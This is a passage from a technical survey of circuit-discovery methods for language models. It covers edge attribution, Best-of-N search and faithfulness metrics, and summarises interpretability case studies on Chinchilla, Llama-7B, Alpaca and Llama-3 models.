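If $a(e)$ is the score of edge $e$ and $x_e$ is 1 for a selected edge and 0 otherwise, the last technique solves

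$$\max \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

with further conditions that give every selected node at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, apart from the input and the output. The program has an unknown for every edge, so it becomes slow on large models. Nikankin and colleagues limited their own experiments to models of up to 2 billion parameters for this reason.

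Bootstrapping is easier to scale because a program that stores each prompt's scores separately can resample them without running the model again. The scores for 1,000 prompts take up 6.4 gigabytes with Llama-3-8B and 159 gigabytes with Llama-3-70B. But the published confidence interval is probably too narrow, because its formula divides the spread of the resampled averages by the square root of the number of resamples. That spread already measures the uncertainty of the average score, so the filter keeps more doubtful edges than its 95% level suggests.

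The gains were small. Integer programming with a positive–negative ratio improved the CMD in four of six combinations of model and task, by at most 0.003, and worsened it in the other two, by up to 0.010. In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores that were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are too inaccurate for better selection to help much.

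*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* also lists results for this entry on Llama-3.1-8B. Its CPR was 2.39 on the Mary-and-John task and 1.22 on the colour questions, compared with 2.08 and 1.05 for EAP-IG. These comparisons are approximate because the EAP-IG figures match those from the public test prompts, while the entries were tested on private ones. Both methods had a CMD of 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task, but on the colour questions the entry's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG, so its circuits did that task better but matched the model less well.

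Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged EAP scores with those from edge pruning. Their entry had the best average CPR in the shared task, but they ran it only on the two smallest models. The organisers found no clear winner and didn't compare the methods' compute. The shared task therefore gives little reason to replace EAP-IG with a more elaborate method on an 8-billion-parameter model.

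### When a circuit looks dense

The usual faithfulness ratio is unstable for the single-prompt circuits that Wu and Barez look for, because its denominator can be close to zero. For one marketing question, the model's preference for the correct option differed by only 0.12 between the original and the corrupted prompt. A circuit that missed the model's value by 0.14 then had a faithfulness of 2.15. They use a bounded version instead:

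$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\big(|1 - f|,\; 1\big)$$

Normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 if the circuit matches the full model exactly and 0 if its error is at least as large as the gap between the model's results on the original and corrupted prompts.

Their search method, Best-of-N, uses the fact that small changes in the scores can lead to a much better circuit:

1. Ask a language model for nine paraphrases of the question.
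2. Score all edges with EAP-IG, separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the required size from each of the ten score tables.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful one.

On exam questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits found this way with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the graph) had an average NDF of 0.4. Plain EAP-IG did not reach 0.4 even with 300,000 edges (18.8%). In Llama-3.2-1B, Best-of-N reached 0.6 with 5,000 edges, while plain EAP-IG needed 200,000.

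The result for 5,000 edges shows that much of the circuit's apparent density under EAP-IG came from the search. Someone who had run only EAP-IG might have concluded that the model spreads its answer over a large part of the network. Using up to 1,000 gradient steps didn't solve the problem in the 1B model. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and interactions between edges. Researchers should try a different search, or at least vary the scores, before describing a circuit as dense.

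Best-of-N chooses and scores a circuit on the same prompt, so luck can raise the score. Wu and Barez tested this on astronomy questions in the 1B model by choosing the best of ten random circuits. The chosen circuits stayed at an NDF of about 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so luck explains only part of the improvement. Between 50,000 and about 200,000 edges, however, the best random circuit beat plain EAP-IG.

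A circuit with an NDF of 0.4 is also far from a complete explanation, since it misses the model's value by 60% of the gap. The ten circuits for one question can differ considerably. For one Mary-and-John prompt in GPT-2 small, seven circuits of 500 edges, including one found from the whole dataset, had only 66 edges in common.

The search takes longer because it needs ten rounds of scoring and ten circuit runs for every size. In the 1B model, it averaged 132 seconds per circuit, compared with 9.5 seconds for plain EAP-IG with the same number of steps. Wu and Barez can skip some of the runs by combining circuits already found at neighbouring sizes, but the resulting circuits are less faithful.

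The additional testing can help later experiments. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias, Wu and Barez looked for gender-related features in the most and least faithful of ten circuits. Removing the features found in the most faithful circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful one.

### What a passing score leaves open

A faithful circuit may lack some of the components that the full model uses, such as backup heads. Researchers sometimes look for omissions by disabling the circuit and running the rest of the model. If the rest still answers correctly, the circuit is missing something. Failure is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because damaging part of a mechanism can be enough to break it. In Wu and Barez's experiments, the rest of the model failed whether the circuit was good or bad. Mueller and colleagues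 consider completeness impossible to measure in practice unless the true circuit is already known.

A circuit can also matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks. For each prompt, they picked the top 10% of components, and they built the task's circuit from the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on its own task and on the others.

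With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of these heads attended mainly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Such shared components may be necessary for almost anything the model does.

Circuits of single MLP neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. A task's circuit typically contained only 3.9% of the neurons in an individual prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLPs. Circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

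These experiments cover nodes in models with at most 4 billion parameters. Two edge circuits could use the same MLPs but connect them differently, so edges might overlap less than nodes. Still, a good faithfulness score alone can't show that a circuit is specific to its task, or that the model uses the same circuit for every prompt.

Testing for specificity takes little compute once the circuits have been found. Disabling each of six circuits on 200 prompts from each of six tasks takes 7,200 forward passes, or about six seconds for Llama-3-8B with 20-token prompts at the ideal rate. Finding the circuits for the other tasks takes longer than the test.

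### Choosing a method and a check

The budgets below are rough and refer to Llama-3-8B unless the table gives another model. They combine the earlier estimates with the published runs. Showing that a circuit is specific to one task also requires disabling it while the model performs other tasks.

| Purpose | Budget | Method | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the important heads and MLPs | Up to 12 GPU-hours | Exact patching of each component | Run the selected components together, and patch groups to reveal backups |
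| Find the edges for one task | One GPU for minutes to hours | EAP-IG, keeping the top edges | Faithfulness at several small sizes on new prompts |
| Find edges in a 70B model | Three or more 80 GB GPUs | EAP, one prompt pair at a time | The same, plus exact patching of a shortlist |
| Find a very sparse circuit for one task | Hundreds of GPU-hours | Edge Pruning | New prompts and several random starting points |
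| Explain one answer | About 14 times as long as plain EAP-IG | Best-of-N | Comparison with the best of equally many random circuits |
| Explain one answer in readable features | One GPU, if dictionaries exist | Attribution graph | Changing the features in the real model, and reporting the share of errors |
| Explore text without corrupted prompts | Little more than a forward pass for short prompts | Information flow routes | Patching before any causal claim |

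## What studies of 7 to 70 billion parameter models have found

Five studies published between 2023 and 2025 each traced how a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters does one task. None searched over all the model's edges. The researchers tested attention heads, MLPs, neurons or parts of the residual stream, and they made by hand many of the choices that an automated search would make.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

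Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Like Llama-3-70B, it has 80 layers of 64 heads, for a total of 5,200 heads and MLPs and, by the edge formula, about 39.7 million edges.

The task comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of exam-style questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends where the model must give a letter. The model must work out which answer is correct and then find the letter in front of it. Lieberum and colleagues mainly studied how it finds the letter.

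Smaller models could not have replaced Chinchilla here. With five solved examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 7 and 1 billion parameters scored 26% and 25%, about chance. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher, 32%, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' text instead of their letters. It seems to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to match it to the right letter.

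To find the components that write the letter to the output, Lieberum and colleagues used logit attribution. The final residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own term to the logits:

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the component's output on prompt $p$, $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the factor that normalises the final stream, and $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the part of the output matrix that gives the scores of the four letters. Raising all four scores equally doesn't help the model choose, so the researchers subtracted the mean. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the score of A and 0.4 to each of the others, the mean is 0.8 and the head's net contribution to A is 1.2.

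One forward pass per prompt gives the contribution of each of Chinchilla's 5,200 components. Across 128 prompts from six subjects that the model is especially good at, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of all positive contributions.

The researchers then patched each of these 45 components with its value from a question that had a different correct letter. They don't report the compute, but at the ideal rate used earlier, patching the 45 components on 1,024 pairs of 100-token prompts would take about 27 minutes of GPU time, compared with 52 hours for all 5,200 components.

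Logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output, so it can miss components that act through others. Head 18 in layer 24 made a small direct contribution, but patching it had one of the largest effects. It was still among the 45 components, though a head with no direct contribution would have been excluded.

Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy. The researchers ran the model on one question but replaced these components' values with those from a run on another question, and the model then usually answered with the second question's letter. This shows that the components carry the answer to the output. It doesn't show how the model computes that answer, because the replacement values came from an intact run in which every earlier component had run normally.

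### What the letter heads look for

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the last token. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the correct answer and raise that letter's score. Of the other heads, some attend to all four labels about equally, some always favour one letter, and some attend to the last few tokens and appear to amplify what is already there.

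A label comes before the text of its answer, so the model cannot store at the label whether that text is correct. The correct letter heads must get this information elsewhere. The researchers patched edges into these heads' queries and found three "content gatherer" heads, including the one in layer 24. The content gatherers attend to the end of the correct answer's text and bring information about it to the last token, where it determines which label the correct letter heads attend to.

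They next tried to work out what the queries and keys represent. For each correct letter head, they collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels over 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of variation. Three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation. Replacing the full 128-dimensional queries and keys with these three-dimensional versions did not noticeably change how the heads affected the answer.

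Three dimensions are not very surprising, because four labels give four clusters of keys, and the centres of four equally common clusters always fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The compression shows that differences within a cluster, such as those due to the subject of the question, hardly matter to these heads, but it doesn't show what distinguishes one cluster from another.

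One hypothesis was that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that the key for B means "second item". The heads should then work equally well with other labels. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
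| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

Chinchilla did badly on the number prompts even without patching, so that result is little evidence for or against the hypothesis. The result for random letters is more informative. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, so they distinguished the labels less clearly. The heads seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

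Lieberum and colleagues also described what the heads do as a short program that looks up the number of the correct item and copies that item's label. They warn that names such as "item number" are only approximately right, and that the details the program leaves out probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

### What "scales" means in the Chinchilla study

The paper concludes that logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching scale to a model of this size. All three help locate a mechanism by showing which components contribute, where they attend and whether changing them changes the answer. None of them shows what a vector means, and the paper describes its results on that question as mixed.

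Some of the localisation results are also puzzling. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and nearly all 45 components had negative effects on questions where the correct answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that other components compensate for the patch, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small, but didn't confirm this.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in an informal summary that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, but that the infrastructure caused a lot of trouble and finding the circuit took many months of manual work. He guesses that the meaning of such features is messy in models of every size. If so, researchers could study the problem in small models, where experiments run much faster.

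### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked whether further training gives a model a new circuit or improves an existing one. Each prompt in their task lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

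Researchers searched for attention heads in Llama-7B with path patching, which patches the connection between two components. They started at the output and looked for the heads that most directly affected the correct answer, then for the heads that most affected those, and so on. They chose how many heads to keep in each of four groups, 90 in total, and then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, leaving 72 of the model's 1,024 heads.

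The paper doesn't report the compute used. With 300 examples of about 65 tokens, running one pass for each head on each example would take about 12 minutes of GPU time at the ideal rate, so four rounds would take under an hour.

The four groups work in sequence. The first collects information at the earlier mention of "F", the second brings it to the later mention, and the third moves it to the last token. The fourth uses that information to attend to "apple" and copies the word to the output.

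To find out what information the heads pass along, Prakash and colleagues trained masks to pick out the heads responsible for a particular change between two prompts. The heads carried the position in the text where the box appeared, rather than the box's name or contents.

They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. In each test, they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with their averages. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were both fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, but Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights.

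| Model | Additional training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% or 1%, so the 72 heads matter in all four models. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, these heads alone did better than the complete Llama-7B, which suggests that fine-tuning improved the existing circuit. Copying activations of the circuit's components from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its answers. Holding two such models in memory at once takes about 28 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

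The original circuit accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Training on arithmetic had apparently brought in additional heads.

The ratio of 1.00 for Llama-7B means that the circuit and the full model match in accuracy, at about 66%, but they could be answering different questions correctly. The circuit also keeps every MLP, so the result doesn't show which MLPs matter or what they do.

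### Testing hypotheses in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, began with possible explanations and looked for evidence of each one in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The first two studies instead located components and then tried to interpret them. Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

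One hypothesis was that Alpaca computes two intermediate facts, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. If so, replacing one of these facts with its value from another prompt should change the answer predictably. Suppose the first prompt asks about $1.50 with bounds of $2.50 and $7.50, and the second about $9.50 with bounds of $3.50 and $8.50. The answer to both is "no". But replacing the first prompt's lower-bound result with the second's should change the first answer to "yes", because both conditions would then be true.

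A fact like this needn't correspond to single entries of the activation vector, so Wu and colleagues trained a rotation of the vector that gathers the fact into a few entries. Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (Boundless DAS), computes

$$x' = R^{-1}\big((1-M)\circ R\,x_1 + M\circ R\,x_2\big)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations for the two prompts, $R$ is the rotation, and $M$ is a mask that selects which rotated entries to swap. Gradient descent adjusts both $R$ and $M$ so that the model's new answer matches the predicted one as often as possible.

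The researchers tested four hypotheses. For each, the table shows the highest share of answers that matched the prediction at any location, and the approximate share for a random rotation.

| Intermediate values in the hypothesis | Best match | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
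| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both bounds together as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The comparisons with the bounds fit much better than the alternatives. Each fact took up only 5% to 10% of the vector, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. The learned rotations kept working with different bounds, with irrelevant sentences before the instruction, and with "True" and "False" as the answers.

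These further tests matter because the method is flexible enough to find meaningless patterns. In a model with random weights, which could not do the task at all, the method reached a match of up to 69%, but that result fell to zero in every further test.

Training one rotation took about 1.5 hours on a single A100. All the experiments took about two weeks on 16 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours, close to the 5,000 estimated for the entire CodeLlama-13B paper. The compute depends on how many locations and hypotheses the researchers test, not on the number of edges. Wu and colleagues tested only seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

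The memory needed for a rotation grows with the square of the vector's width. The rotation has 16.8 million entries in Alpaca and would have 67 million in a model as wide as Llama-3-70B. The method treats each token position separately, and Wu and colleagues note that rotating ten positions together would take more memory than an A100 GPU has.

The study shows that Alpaca represents the two comparisons and roughly where it does so, but not which attention heads and MLPs compute them. A fifth, untested hypothesis might fit equally well. Even finding a suitable task was hard, because models with 7 to 30 billion parameters failed at most of the multi-step problems tried.

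### Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in four models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They asked whether the models calculate with a general method, such as adding in columns, or remember the answers from training.

One study patched every head and MLP at each token position, using 100 prompts for each of the four arithmetic operations. In Llama-3-8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of these heads appeared in all four circuits. They copy the first number, the operation and the second number to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

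The circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but a circuit can score high on this measure and still give the wrong answer. Faithfulness is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and a model with only average activations scores 0. For example, if a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer the highest logit, 20, and the unscaled score with average activations is 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

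Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differed between operations, so the team analysed a separate set of 3,200 for each.

Most of the neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder or to particular digits. Many neurons each add a little to the correct number's score, though none of them calculates the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern from a list they wrote by hand.

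Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the matching prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was usually smaller on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several patterns that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated patterns.

The results for Llama-3-70B were similar, and disabling the relevant neurons had a clearer effect than in the older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers loaded the 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision on four 80-gigabyte A100s, but used a single 48-gigabyte GPU for each of the smaller models.

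Neuron-level patching is practical for this task because each prompt has only four tokens. Testing every neuron in the later layers on 400 prompts would take about 4 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B and 180 for Llama-3-70B at the ideal rate. Prompts of 100 tokens would take about 25 times as long.

The explanation accounts less well for the model's mistakes. On average, prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, although these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The study also covers only models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit might calculate differently.

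### Belief tracking in Llama-3-70B-Instruct

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model had to state what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

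The researchers patched the whole residual stream at selected tokens, one layer at a time, instead of testing attention heads. In one experiment, they used the story above and asked what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee". A second story mentions Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the run on the second story into the run on the original.

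Copying the residual stream after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by that point the stream contains the answer itself. Copying it at layers between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which isn't the correct answer in either story. At those layers, the stream contains something like "the first drink mentioned", and the model then looks up the first drink in the story it is processing.

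From a series of such experiments, Prakash and colleagues reconstructed the following steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the people and containers carry markers of their order, such as "first person" or "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds the markers of the person and container it belongs to, along with its own.
3. When the question comes, the markers of the person and container in it reach the last token by layer 34. The model uses them to find the matching drink and retrieves that drink's marker.
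4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the drink's marker to look up the word itself.

The paper calls a retrieval a lookback when the model places the same marker at two tokens so that the later one can attend to the earlier one.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model appears to use another lookback to give Bob the information about Carla's drink. The researchers found where this happens but not exactly what the lookback retrieves, which can't be determined using stories with only two people.

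Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. Patching all 80 layers for each pair takes 6,400 forward passes, or about 8 minutes of GPU time at the ideal rate with prompts of roughly 200 tokens. The method needs little memory beyond the weights, since storing the residual stream at every layer takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, compared with 85 megabytes for EAP's source differences. The experiments ran on two 80-gigabyte A100s. The researchers also studied Llama-3.1-405B, which they ran remotely through NDIF.

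The layer ranges don't show which heads perform the lookbacks. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, and the prompt stated the rule that people only know about actions they perform or can see. The results therefore show how the model applies this rule in very simple stories, which is a narrow form of reasoning about beliefs.

### How many components mattered

The studies all found that a small part of the model has a large effect on the task, but their figures measure different things.

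| Model and task | What mattered | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, choosing a letter | 45 of 5,200 heads and MLPs (0.9%) | Everything before the final stage |
| Llama-7B, contents of boxes | 72 of 1,024 heads (7%) | All 32 MLPs, which stayed intact |
| Alpaca, comparing prices | 5% to 10% of the vector for each fact | The components that compute the facts |
| Llama-3-8B, arithmetic | 6 to 20 of 1,024 heads (0.6% to 2%), and about 1.5% of the neurons in each later MLP | Neurons in the earlier MLPs, except for the first |
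| Llama-3-70B, beliefs | A few ranges of layers at particular tokens | The number of heads and MLPs |

The 72 heads and 32 MLPs in Llama-7B are a small set of components, but they have roughly 13,000 possible edges between them, counting query, key and value inputs separately. Path patching tested some of these edges, but it produced a list of heads in four groups with a general direction of flow, not a list of the individual edges.

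The searches over edges in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3-8B, and over features in Gemma 9B, also found small circuits, but their sizes can't be compared directly with these figures.

### Mechanisms that reappeared

In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads determine where the later name mover heads attend, and the name mover heads copy from those positions. The same arrangement recurs in the larger models. In Chinchilla, content gatherer heads influence the queries of the heads that copy the correct letter. In Llama-7B, one group of heads passes information to another about which object to copy.

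The belief study found a similar sequence in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which first retrieves the position of the answer and then the answer. Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads, which continue repeated text, because a lookback places the same information at both tokens.

In all these cases the decisive information affects the queries, so attribution graphs and information flow routes would miss it, as with the Mary-and-John task.

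Small models trained only on modular addition have learned compact general algorithms, but Nikankin and colleagues found no such algorithm for arithmetic in the Llama models. Their result is more consistent with the parallel calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Choices made by hand

All five studies used tasks that the model already did well. The Chinchilla study used six subjects in which the model was strong, and the arithmetic and belief studies kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This selection makes a mechanism easier to find, but the resulting circuits mainly describe how the model succeeds. Only the Alpaca and arithmetic studies looked closely at wrong answers. In Alpaca, the same two comparisons predicted the effect of a swap in up to 71% of cases where the model had originally answered incorrectly.

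The researchers also decided what to look for. They wrote the four hypotheses for Alpaca, listed the kinds of pattern a neuron could respond to in Llama-3-8B, and set the size of each group of heads in Llama-7B. They would have missed any mechanism outside these choices. Lieberum and colleagues call manual circuit analysis very labour-intensive and recommend automating as much of it as possible.

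### Edge searches at 70 billion parameters

None of the three studies of 70-billion-parameter models ran an automated search over all edges. The Chinchilla study came closest, by patching the edges from earlier components into the queries of the correct letter heads. For a head in layer 40, about 2,600 of the model's 39.7 million edges lead into its query. These tests also need much less compute than ACDC's, because the researchers measured only how the receiving head's attention changed. They could calculate this from stored activations without running the rest of the model.

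CodeLlama-13B is the largest model in the automated edge searches described so far. Another group may have searched a larger one, but none of the three 70-billion-parameter studies reports a measured run that could be used to check the estimates for EAP, ACDC or Edge Pruning at that size. Nikankin and colleagues had enough GPU memory for EAP, since they used four 80-gigabyte GPUs and a careful implementation needs only three.

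All the models in these five studies are dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights in every layer. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has several MLPs and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In these models, a clean and a corrupted prompt can pass through different MLPs, so a patch may change which components run as well as what they compute. The five studies don't show how well their methods would handle these changes in routing.
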